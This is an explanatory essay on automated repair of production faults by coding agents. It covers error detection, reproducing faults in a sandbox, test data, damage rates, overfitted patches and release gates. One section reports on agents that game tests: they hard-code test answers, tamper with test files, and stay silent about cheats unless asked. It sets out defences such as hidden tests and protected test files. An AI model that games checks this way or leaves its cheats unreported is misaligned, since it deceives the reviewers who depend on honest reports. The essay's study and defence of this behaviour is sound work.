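When a program crashes outright, nobody needs statistics to notice. But most live systems log some errors all the time, from dropped connections and other companies' outages, and a new fault can hide among them. Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes how he separates the two at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. His pipeline checks one of LangChain's own agents after every release:

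1. **Build.** The pipeline collects the build and server logs. If the new version failed to build, it sends the error and the latest code change straight to a coding agent called Open SWE.
2. **Baseline.** To find subtler faults, it gathers all the errors from the previous seven days.
3. **Grouping.** It replaces identifiers, timestamps and long numbers with placeholders and cuts each message to 200 characters. Messages that now match share an "error signature" and count as the same error.
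4. **Watching.** For 60 minutes after the release, it counts the new version's errors by signature.
5. **Testing.** For each signature, it works out the usual hourly rate and the probability of seeing so high a count by chance. If that probability is below 5%, it flags the signature. It flags a signature that is missing from the baseline only if the error occurs repeatedly.
6. **Triage.** A second agent receives the error and the latest code change. It sorts the changed files into types, such as running code, tests and documentation. If only tests or documentation changed, the release is very unlikely to be the cause. If running code changed, the agent must link the error to a specific changed line.
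7. **Repair.** If the triage agent finds such a link, Open SWE writes a fix and opens a pull request for Suresh to review.

The placeholders in step 3 are only for grouping, not for protecting privacy. A customer's name or email address would stay in the signature, so the exporter still has to remove it.

This pipeline would probably miss the fault in the reminder job. If the booking service releases a new version at three in the afternoon, the watch ends at four, ten hours before the job runs. The triage agent also compares only the last two versions, but the sign-up form changed a week ago. Suresh acknowledges this second limit and adds that showing the agent more changes makes the cause harder to pinpoint. The limit may matter quite often. Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared over 14,000 defects and found that those surfacing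 after release were concentrated in older, frequently modified components.

### How many alarms are false

Step 5 uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of *k* events in a period when λ events are expected and each occurs independently of the others:

P(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

Suppose an error occurred 168 times in the past week, or once an hour on average. The probability of four or more in the hour after a release is

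1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9%. For three or more it is 8.0%, so the fourth error triggers the alarm.

The pipeline applies the 5% threshold to every signature, so 50 signatures can produce an average of up to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms per release. The true figure is usually lower because error counts are whole numbers. If every signature averages one error an hour, each has a 0.019 chance of a false alarm, and the expected number is 50 × 0.019 = 0.95. Even then, about 62% of faultless releases would trigger at least one alarm.

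This test handles rare errors poorly. An error that occurred once in the past week has only a 0.6% chance of occurring in any given hour, so a single occurrence is enough to trigger an alarm. The same is true of any error that occurred up to eight times in the week. A brand-new error has to occur repeatedly to trigger an alarm, even though it is better evidence of a new fault.

Dividing the threshold by the number of signatures reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. At 0.1% instead of 5%, the 50 signatures together produce at most 0.05 false alarms per release on average. But an error that normally occurs once an hour must then occur six times in an hour to be flagged. If a real fault raises its rate to four an hour, the original test detects it 57% of the time and the stricter one only 21%. A loose test followed by triage is therefore a sensible choice, especially for a confined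 agent, where a false alarm wastes computing time and perhaps a morning of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect production.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. If the texting service drops one connection and the job retries three times, that one event adds four errors to the log, enough to trigger the alarm in the example above. In one of the 30 incidents that Sillito and Kutomi studied in *Failures and Fixes* (2020), programs kept retrying failed writes to an overloaded database, which added to the load until the database shut down.

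The usual error rate also varies with the time of day. An error that occurs 24 times every night between two and three, and never otherwise, averages one an hour over the week. A release at two in the morning will trigger the alarm every time, even though the error rate is normal for that hour. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days would help, but a week of data then provides only seven hours of baseline.

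Suresh relies on the triage agent to catch such cases, and gives no figures for how often it is right. AI diagnosis is still generally unreliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared, on 90 cases, systems that find the cause of a failure, and their first answers scored between 15.6% and 77.2%. The best system, Codex, scored 81.4% when the fault was in a service but 63.6% when it was in an underlying machine.

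Some companies therefore have a second agent check the first. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a validator agent that compares the triage agent's evidence and plan with the original alert. The validator can rewrite the plan, or reject it and pass the matter to a person. But it only judges existing evidence, while reproducing the fault produces new evidence.

### Making the fault happen again

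In the sandbox, reproduction takes five steps:

1. Load the exact version of the code that failed, with production's settings but none of its secrets.
2. Create the condition that the evidence suggests, such as an invented customer with no phone number.
3. Write a test that runs the job and fails in the same way, with the same error at the same line.
4. Run the test several times to see whether it fails every time.
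5. Save the test and its output where the agent can't change them, and only then start on a patch.

Step 3 is difficult for agents. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes tests meant to fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The agent wrote a plausible test for 28% of 80 human-reported bugs, compared with 10% for an earlier method. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), only about 40% of the agents' tests triggered the bug. Both results are from the first half of 2025, and current models may do considerably better, but a failing test doesn't prove that the agent has found the right fault.

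The test may not be running the faulty code. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes environments that load an installed copy of a package instead of the source code under investigation. The paper allows stand-ins only for AI models and the network, and requires everything else in the test to be the real program. The traps for outbound messages fit that rule because they replace the texting service and leave the reminder job unchanged.

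Step 5 guards against agents deleting their reproduction tests, which leaves reviewers to trust that the fault was reproduced. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) looked at repairs that arrived without a test and found that the agent had usually written one and then deleted it. In 77% of these cases it had treated the test as temporary, and in the other 23% it couldn't get the test to work.

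### What a sandbox misses

Some faults don't appear in a sandbox because it differs from production in the conditions that trigger them. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, read 119 bug reports from users of desktop and web software and judged that 70% of the faults would have been extremely hard to find by testing before release.

The study asks whether testers could have foreseen each fault. A confined agent has an easier job, because the failure has already happened. Most of these faults escaped testing because there were too many combinations of settings, files and inputs to try, and the error report narrows those down. Only two of the 83 hard faults depended on conditions that nobody could have created at the time of testing. Once the program was in the right state, 54 of the 70 faults for which the researchers could count the steps took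 three user actions or fewer to reproduce.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) is more encouraging still. It examined 198 failures in five large data systems that normally run on many machines. A test of a single component could reproduce 77% of the failures, and 98% could be reproduced with no more than three machines. In 84%, the log contained every event that had triggered the failure. The sample somewhat overstates how often failures can be reproduced, because it includes only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, and a failure that nobody can reproduce is less likely to get that far.

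The faults that remain hard tend to involve one of five differences:

| Difference | A fault that testing missed | How to bring it into the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A new database setup worked until the daily peak, then could not keep up (Sillito and Kutomi) | Replay invented requests at production's peak rate |
| Timing | New logging code filled the disk, but only after running longer than the test had (Sillito and Kutomi) | Start with an almost full disk, or run for longer |
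| Real data | A version-control tool failed on folders whose names ended in a space (Gazzola and colleagues) | Reproduce the odd feature in an invented record |
| Third-party behavior | A tool could not connect after an outside service changed its login method (Gazzola and colleagues) | Have the local stand-in replay the service's recorded responses |
| Configuration | Production kept its cache on several machines and the test system on one, so the faulty code never ran (Sillito and Kutomi) | Export production's actual settings |

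Ramp, a financial software company, has its agent reproduce bugs in a sandbox that can make real API requests, according to Ramp Labs' *Our 10,000-user app has one AI monitor for every 75 lines*. This makes outside services behave realistically, but it requires dropping the ban on outbound messages.

Configuration is the easiest difference to overlook, because a team may believe that it has an exact description of production. Many teams define their servers and settings in code and build both production and the sandbox from it, but production then drifts from that code. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which draws on interviews at a major cloud provider, gives the example of engineers who fix an emergency by hand and never copy the change back into the code. *Demo* (2026), a paper about a tool that detects drift, cites industry data indicating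 that two-thirds of organizations see measurable drift every week. Once production has drifted, a sandbox built from the code alone no longer matches it.

Omitting small details of the environment can prevent a failure from being reproduced. *Taming the Drift* (2026) reports that an earlier collection of build failures left out some build settings and the machine type, and 38% of its cases would not fail again on another computer. Differences between machines can also make a bad fix look good. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a team developed on Linux but ran its agent system on macOS, which has an older version of the command shell. One fix passed in development and then shipped broken twice in one day.

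*Preproduction Deploys* (2021) concludes from such problems that test copies of cloud systems are not worth the trouble, and that developers should test new code in production. This is reasonable for code that people have written and reviewed, but an imperfect copy is still a much better place to test a repair agent's unreviewed guesses.

### Synthetic, masked and copied data

The sandbox needs customer records, which can be synthetic (invented), masked (real, with the identifying parts replaced) or copied (real and unchanged).

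| Data | Realism | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Contains only the oddities that somebody thought to include | Very low, unless the generator repeats real records it worked from |
| Masked | Keeps most real patterns, but may tidy away the one that caused the fault | Moderate, because a booking history or a note may still identify someone |
| Copied | Complete at the moment of copying | High, because anyone who gets into the sandbox has the customers' details |

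Masking real data can remove the detail that causes the fault, such as a space at the end of a name. Synthetic data may never contain such a detail. For example, Gazzola and colleagues mention a word processor that crashed on documents longer than 375 pages, which short sample letters would never have revealed.

Copying real data for repairs is legal in some circumstances, but the copies tend to be kept after the repair is finished. Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation* reports that Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied about a third of its customer data into a test database after a technical problem in April 2018. In September 2019, an ethical hacker broke into the database and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints for keeping the copy almost a year and a half after it had served its purpose,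 according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The EU's Court of Justice later held that the bloc's data protection law does not necessarily forbid copying personal data into a database to find and correct errors, as Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles* explains.

For unattended repair, it makes sense to start with synthetic records and add realism only if they don't reproduce the fault. The exporter can describe the failing record without revealing it by stating each field's type and length, whether it is empty, and whether it contains unusual characters. For record 4,001, "phone: empty" is all the agent needs. If a description isn't enough, a person can export a few masked records and set a date to delete them. Copied data should stay out of the agent's sandbox.

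### When the fault does not appear

If the agent can't reproduce the fault within a set number of attempts, it should stop and write a report. A failed reproduction doesn't mean production is healthy. The sandbox may lack the right condition, or the agent may have had trouble operating the program. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), agents tried to reproduce bugs in web pages, and 60% to 74% of the failures came mainly from difficulty handling the page itself, such as when a button was hidden behind another element. Some faults are also intermittent. Sillito and Kutomi cite a study of space missions in which 36.5% of the faults could not be reliably reproduced.

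If the agent can't reproduce the fault in the sandbox, it may patch something anyway. For example, the fault might occur only when a customer has no phone number, while every invented customer in the sandbox has one. The tests passed before the patch, so they will also pass after it, whether or not it fixes the fault.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google in which a model read 174 bug reports and predicted which ones a repair agent was likely to fix. The agent skipped the rest, and a second check filtered out doubtful patches. Without these filters, 11% of the patches were successful. Skipping unlikely bugs alone raised this to 21%, filtering patches alone raised it to 29%, and a strict combination of the two raised it to 53%. Developers saw patches for fewer bugs as a result. That is a loss if some of the missing patches would have worked,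 but at an 11% success rate a reviewer reads about nine patches to find a good one, and will probably stop reading carefully well before that.

A report without a fix can still save work. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that investigated nightly test failures at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. The engineers valued the log evidence the agents had found even when they rejected the proposed cause. They had less use for detailed reasoning and repeated descriptions of the error. The agent's report should therefore be short:

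- the error, with the relevant lines of the log
- the conditions it tried and what happened each time
- the known differences between the sandbox and production
- the evidence that would settle the question, such as the format of the failing record
- any suspected cause, clearly labeled as unconfirmed

For the reminder job, the agent might report that the run stopped after 4,000 texts, with 8,000 customers still waiting for a reminder, and that it could not reproduce the crash with ten invented customers. It would then ask which fields of record 4,001 are empty, which a developer can answer in a minute.

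## Checking that the repair is correct

A sandbox limits the harm a bad patch can do during testing, but it doesn't make the patch any better. If the agent's patch for the reminder job puts the wrong time in half the customers' texts, the sandbox traps those texts, but the same patch would mislead thousands of people in production. Somebody therefore has to check whether the patch is correct before it leaves the sandbox, and the agent's own opinion is poor evidence that it is.

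### Repair rate and damage rate

A language model that looks for bugs with no outside check often breaks working code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some faulty. They asked a model to fix any bugs it found, then repeatedly gave it the resulting code with the same request. The model saw only the current code, with no test results or record of its earlier edits. The researchers ran hidden tests to check whether each version was correct. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small and dated by late 2026.

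They measured two rates:

- The repair rate, *a*, is the chance that one pass makes a faulty program correct.
- The damage rate, *b*, is the chance that one pass makes a correct program faulty.

In one setting, Flash-Lite started from correct submissions and made one small edit per pass, with randomness turned off. Its repair rate was 0.062 and its damage rate was 0.293.

These two numbers determine whether a blind pass over a collection of programs helps. If a share *f* of the programs is faulty, one pass changes the share of correct programs by

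*f* × *a* − (1 − *f*) × *b*

This is positive only if

*f* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) = 0.293 ÷ 0.355 ≈ 83%

The repair pass fixes more programs than it breaks only if more than 83% of them are faulty to begin with. With 1,000 programs, half of them faulty, it would fix 31 and break about 147.

If the passes continue, the share of correct programs moves toward the point where repairs and damage cancel out:

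*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) = 0.062 ÷ 0.355 ≈ 17%

With these rates, a collection that starts out entirely correct would be about 40% correct after three passes and 27% after five.

The 17% is a calculation, not a result Wang-Lin and colleagues observed, and it holds only if both rates stay constant, which they don't. With the same model and settings, the repair rate was only 0.023 when the starting submission was faulty. It may be easier for a model to undo its own recent edit than to find somebody else's mistake. Many runs also reached a version that the model no longer changed.

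The chosen setting is one of 16, and the rates varied widely among them. The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in 15. In the exception, Flash-Lite rewrote whole files that had started out faulty, with a repair rate of 0.101 and a damage rate of 0.073, so the break-even share was 42%. Stronger models that can run tests may have quite different rates.

### Repair cycles

Some runs never settled on a final version. In one, Flash-Lite changed the formula for the length of a piece of text from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back on the next pass. Because it had no record of its earlier edits, it would have repeated these two changes forever.

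Such cycles were more common when the model made one small edit at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. Some alternated between a correct and a faulty version, so whether the final program worked depended on which pass came last. A program that runs the repair loop can store a fingerprint of every version to detect a cycle, and stop when a fingerprint recurs.

Making the model less likely to edit isn't enough; it also needs better information about which programs are broken. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that controlled how readily it made changes. When they suppressed that pattern, the loop left every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones.

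### What outside checks change

Failing tests can provide that information. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems and showed them the error after each failure. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one set of problems and 16 to 30 points on another. Specific errors were easiest to repair. On the first set, the models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. A reminder job that crashes is therefore probably easier to repair than one that sends a text with the wrong time.

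However, this experiment couldn't have recorded any damage, because work on a program stopped as soon as it passed the same tests that determined its score, so scores could only rise. The study is therefore weak evidence about damage, but its stopping rule is a good model for a repair loop, since an agent that stops at the first passing version has no chance to break it.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured repair and damage separately in *Looping Is Not Reliability*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B faulty and correct versions of the same short functions, with an up-to-date test report. The model repaired 120 of 135 faulty programs and damaged 4 of 135 correct ones, so the break-even share was 4 ÷ 124, or about 3%. Without test results, it repaired 126 and damaged 10, so the share was about 7%. Most of the difference from 83% therefore seems to come from the easier tasks and the different model, not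 from the test reports.

An outdated test report can be worse than no report. When the model received a failure report from an older, faulty version of the same program, it damaged 34 of the 135 correct programs. In one task given to a smaller model, the program had to shift letters by 4 places. The old report came from a version that shifted them by 12, and the smaller model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The repair loop should therefore label each test report with the fingerprint of the code it describes and discard the report when that code changes.

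Tests helped more with deciding when to stop. Gao and colleagues compared how 900 recorded runs of the smaller model, each with three revisions, would have turned out under different stopping rules.

| What has to approve the program | Runs that ended with an approved program | Wrong among the approved programs | Runs that ended with an approved, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
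| A larger model | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The model that wrote it, plus the tests it can see | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| The model that wrote it, plus tests it can't see | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

The measured rate of zero comes from only 30 tasks, and Gao and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The visible tests also increased the number of correct programs, because the loop kept working on failures that the model would otherwise have accepted.

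These checks can also reduce the number of successful repairs. In a separate live comparison, a stricter loop accepted only patches that passed extra tests and otherwise kept the last good version. It reduced the number of correct programs damaged from 13 of 135 to none, but it also reduced the number of faulty programs repaired from 100 of 135 to 93. A trial of a similar loop on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects was inconclusive because the agents finished too few tasks.

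Checks that don't use a model can also improve the diagnosis. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had four models translate logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal specifications for a solver. When a model reviewed and repaired its own work, it broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%). When fixed rules made the diagnosis instead, repairs broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). The rules checked for problems such as contradictory requirements or a number of objects that didn't match the problem statement.

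The better system also accepted a rewrite only if it reduced the total weight of the problems the rules had found. Since that total had to fall every time, the loop couldn't cycle. The rules still flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications in one group of tests, but the acceptance check rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken them.

These percentages are for specifications and may not carry over to ordinary program code. The same kind of rule is easy to write for the reminder job, though: every customer with a usable number gets exactly one text. The method can also miss omissions. A specification that leaves out a requirement can run without any error, so checking it against the rules reveals no problem. A reminder job that skips a customer without reporting it can pass in the same way.

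### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch is overfitted if it passes the available tests without correctly fixing the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, which passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so Django has to convert a password stored as a number. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that left out the conversion still passed.

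Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software tasks. They first added tests for code that the correct patch affected but no existing test ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers looked for tests that rejected valid alternatives and loosened them, but some of the new tests may still be too strict.

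A test that reproduces the original fault doesn't rule out overfitting either. Researchers often judge such a test by whether it fails on the faulty code and passes on a known fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the test accepts other correct patches and rejects wrong ones. If the test for the reminder job checks only for a crash, it will accept a patch that stops the run at record 4,001 and reports success.

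The gap can be much larger when an agent builds an entire program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 points lower. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

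Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary unfinished work. The gap was also smaller for smaller programs, at most 21 points when the reference program was under 10,000 lines. A two-line patch to a reminder job therefore carries less of this risk than writing a new database.

### Agents that change or special-case the tests

An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering, which includes editing expected results and adding markers that make the test program skip a test. The paper treats code written to fit the visible tests, such as a branch that recognizes a sample input, as a separate problem. In the reminder job, an agent could tamper with the test by deleting the line that counts the texts, or fit the code to the test by adding a condition that skips only the invented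 customer named "Test Customer 4".

Researchers can measure how often models cheat by giving them tasks with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that no correct program can pass the tests, which makes any pass a cheat. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Truthgate* (2026) ran such tasks on three Claude 5.5 models and found that cheating didn't rise steadily with a model's strength. In every spontaneous cheat, the model wrote a special case into the program rather than changing the tests. The models admitted every cheat when asked but almost never mentioned one unasked.

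The rate depends on the problems. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, three commercial agents wrote test answers into their programs at rates of 0% to 2.1% on one group of problems and 22.2% to 44.4% on another. No agent modified a test file in the second group.

Coding agents seem to tamper with tests rarely in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent added a skip marker, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

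Agents may cheat mainly when they can't pass the tests honestly, which would reconcile these results. A repair agent may face that situation more often than other coding agents, because the test may check for the wrong behavior, or the real fault may lie in a texting service that the sandbox has replaced with a stand-in. "Not fixed" should therefore be an acceptable result for the agent to report. It also makes sense to ask the agent whether any part of the patch applies only to the tests, though it may not answer honestly.

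Write-protecting the test files stops tampering but not special cases in the program, which need a separate check. *FrogNano* (2026) and *TestJack* (2026) describe several signs to look for in a patch:

- It catches the reported error and ignores it.
- It changes only the tests.
- It adds a test that cannot fail.
- It contains names, numbers or file paths copied from the tests.
- It checks whether it is running inside a test.

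Ignoring every error is especially tempting for the reminder job because it would get past the missing phone number, but it would also hide a complete failure of the texting service. For suspected special cases, *TestJack* recommends changing the input slightly and running the program again. If the patch works when the fourth customer has no number but fails when the seventh customer has none instead, the agent has fitted it to the test.

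### How many attempts to allow

In Arimbur's experiment, the first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to five attempts to repair faulty Python programs, with a failing test each time. Most of the successful repairs again came in the first two attempts, after which the models tended to revisit the same places and make similar changes.

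More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong patch passes the tests. Suppose each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the agent never finds the right fix, the chance that at least one wrong patch passes is about 14% after three attempts (1 − 0.95³) and about 64% after 20. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches didn't reliably eliminate the gap between results on visible and hidden tests.

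An early mistake can be hard to reverse. Jaiswal and colleagues gave models a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the program. The models usually recognized it as wrong when asked to judge it, but followed it anyway when asked to repair the code. After several such passes, the researchers let the models diagnose the fault themselves for up to five more passes, but most of the damaged programs still passed no more tests than the original faulty version. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, but in a smaller trial more reasoning didn't improve their repairs.

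A limit of three attempts is reasonable. The second can build on the first, since error messages often help. For three of the four models that Arimbur compared, repairing the previous attempt worked at least as well as starting afresh five times. If the second also fails, the third should start from the original code with a new diagnosis, in case the first diagnosis was wrong.

### When to stop

The break-even formula also implies that the agent should stop attempting repairs once every test passes, because the program is then probably correct and another attempt could break it. Before then, a test that fails because of a real fault shows that the program is incorrect, so another attempt doesn't risk breaking a correct one.

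If 20% of the patches that pass are still wrong, as Yu and colleagues found, then with a repair rate of 0.062 and a damage rate of 0.293, another blind pass would repair about 1% of all the patches (0.2 × 0.062) and break about 23% (0.8 × 0.293). Even with the most favorable rates Wang-Lin and colleagues measured, it would repair about 2% and break about 6%. A strong model may have a much lower damage rate, but unless somebody has measured it on similar code, the agent shouldn't keep trying to improve a patch that passes. Better tests are a safer way to find the remaining wrong patches.

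### A procedure for the reminder job

1. Before the agent writes a patch, check that the saved test that reproduces the crash asks for more than the absence of an error. With ten invented customers, the fourth without a phone number, it should require nine texts, a note telling staff about the missing number, and a normal end to the run.
2. Keep the tests out of the agent's reach. A program outside the sandbox applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code, restores the original test files and test settings, and runs everything in a second sandbox. The agent may propose new tests, but they don't count toward the result.
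3. Add hidden tests. Put the missing number first, last and in two adjacent records, replace a number with spaces, and start one run with some customers already texted. If a hidden test fails, tell the agent only that the patch failed, since details would help it fit the next patch to that test.
4. Test the tests with a few deliberately wrong patches, such as one that ends the run at the missing number and one that ignores every error. If either passes, add a test that catches it.
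5. Run the old tests as well as the new ones after each attempt, and save the code's fingerprint with the results.
6. Stop at the first version that passes everything, and save exactly that version for human review. Otherwise stop when a version recurs or the third attempt fails. In that case, discard the changes and report which tests still fail and what the agent tried.

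## Releasing a repair into production

A sandbox lets only the patch out, because the patch has to reach production to fix anything. Once the booking service releases the patch, the agent's code runs with the live texting key and the live customer table, and neither ban applies to it any longer. Any flaw in the patch therefore reaches production too. The flaw might be a fix that works only for the test customers, the address of a message trap, or a line that a customer's note tricked the agent into adding.

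### From the patch to the full customer list

A release gate is the series of checks between a finished patch and all of its users. For the reminder job, it has six steps:

1. Open a pull request. The program that collects the patch from the sandbox does this, and attaches the error report, the test that failed before the patch and passes after it, the fingerprint of the tested version, and a list of what the sandbox couldn't test.
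2. Have somebody review it who can refuse it. That person has to understand the reminder job and have the authority to leave it broken for another day. If a manager who wants the reminders out by nine can overrule the reviewer, the review is a formality.
3. Run the automated checks again on the exact version that will go live. The main code may have changed since the agent copied it, and two changes that work separately can fail together.
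4. Release the patch to a small share of users, such as 100 of the customers still waiting for a reminder.
5. Monitor what those users receive as well as whether the program crashes. The monitoring has to last until the repaired code has actually run, which for a nightly job may be many hours after the release.
6. Reverse the release if something goes wrong, using a command that somebody has already tried out.

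GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code repositories, enforce something like the first two steps. According to ZDNet Korea's *깃허브, 반복 업무 처리하는 AI 에이전트 공개*, the agents have read-only access by default and can write only through outputs that people can review, such as pull requests and issue comments. But issue comments count as outbound messages, so the second ban would rule them out.

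Automatic reversal is most useful for faults that appear only in live use. The investor Tunguz writes that his personal agent system has reversed 65 of its own bad releases, 42 of them because unit tests (tests of single components) had failed. Such tests can run just as easily before a release, and since late July his system has caught broken code then.

Reversing a repair also brings back the original fault. For the reminder job, the previous version is the one that crashes at record 4,001 and starts again from the top of the list, so a reversal should leave the job stopped until somebody has decided what to do. (An emergency rollback without any review is a separate matter.)

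A rule that pauses a failing program can help, depending on what counts as a failure. Airtop, which makes a tool for building automations, disables an automation by default after three failed runs in a row, and one successful run resets the count. This rule would never disable a nightly job that fails every other night, and it probably wouldn't count a run as failed if the job mistakenly texted everyone twice but ended normally.

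### When a merge is already a release

In many projects, merging a pull request starts a deployment. The hosting company Railway has a switch for this. If the switch is on, a reviewer who merges the patch, expecting a small release later, instead sends it to all 12,000 customers.

That switch may not be the only trigger. The nightly job may fetch the latest code from the main branch each time it starts. A program may merge pull requests as soon as their checks pass. Some hosting services also build and run a preview of each pull request, which could execute the agent's code with real keys before anyone has read it.

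The simplest test for automatic releases is to merge a harmless change, such as a new version label, and watch production for a full day, including one nightly run. If the label appears and nobody released it, an unknown trigger did. Running the same test with an unmerged pull request can reveal a preview deployment.

Airtop's repair agent works on a draft, tests it and notifies the owner. The deployed version doesn't change until the owner deploys the draft. If somebody is already editing a draft, the agent doesn't start a repair.

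### A correct patch that sends 4,000 duplicates

Suppose the agent's patch passes the basic test from earlier, producing nine texts for ten invented customers and a note about the missing phone number. But every trial starts with customers who haven't had a reminder yet. A developer reads the patch, finds nothing wrong and starts the job.

The job starts with the first customer and sends 11,999 texts, including 4,000 duplicates. The code behaves as it did in the sandbox, but in production a third of the customers had already received their reminder.

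The patch therefore has to record who has already received a text, for instance in a table with one row for each customer and booking date, which the job checks before each text. The table starts out empty because the old version never wrote to it, so on its first night the repaired job will text the same 4,000 people again unless somebody first fills the table from the phone company's delivery log.

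Two simple checks would catch the mistake. One is the sandbox trial recommended earlier, which starts with some customers already texted. If three of the ten have been texted and a fourth has no number, the trap should receive six texts. The other is done in production, where a person can run the job in a mode that counts the texts without sending them. If only one number is missing, the count should be 7,999, or slightly lower if some appointments have passed and the job skips them. A count of 11,999 means the job would start again from the beginning of the list.

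### A fault in one request out of 2,000

Rare faults can get through both the sandbox and the small release. Suppose a fault affects one request in 2,000, at random, and the agent makes 3,000 trial requests. The chance that it never sees the fault is

(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 6,000 requests. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about three times as many requests as the number in "one in 2,000".

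The calculation assumes that the trial requests vary as much as real ones. Running the same ten invented customers 300 times also makes 3,000 requests, but if the fault occurs only when a surname contains an apostrophe, and none of the ten surnames does, the agent will never see the fault.

Releasing to a small share of customers has the same weakness, as this table shows for a common fault and a rare one:

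| Customers in the first release | Chance of at least one failure if the fault hits 1 in 50 | Chance if it hits 1 in 2,000 | Average number of failures at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 600 | Over 99.9% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 12,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 6 |

A first release to 600 customers is very likely to expose the common fault, which would then affect about 12 people instead of 240. It will probably miss the rare one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the repair has no faults of that kind.

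The test also depends on how many failures the monitoring detects. If it detects only half, a fault in one request out of 2,000 is as hard to find as one in 4,000, and the chance of missing it in 3,000 requests rises to 47%. A random sample of customers is better than the first 600 on the list, which may all be accounts created before the sign-up form changed.

### More patches than people can read

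Human review is the step most likely to weaken as agents write more code. According to GitHub's annual report, cited in Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

GitHub's repair agent, Agentic Autofix, handles alerts from code scanners, which search programs for security flaws. When a user assigns it an alert, it explores the code, writes a fix, reruns GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, to see whether the alert has gone, and opens a draft pull request. Writing a fix usually takes two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, CodeQL reruns with one particular set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from a company's custom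 queries or from the extended security set. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners.

In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge. Asked about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight, he says customers can group the fixes and set the pace. He advises companies to validate old alerts and remove duplicates first, then start with the flaws that attackers can reach in important systems. He also claims that an earlier version of Autofix raised the fix rate for security backlogs to four times that of people working alone. He doesn't explain how GitHub measured this, and the rate doesn't show how many of the fixes were correct.

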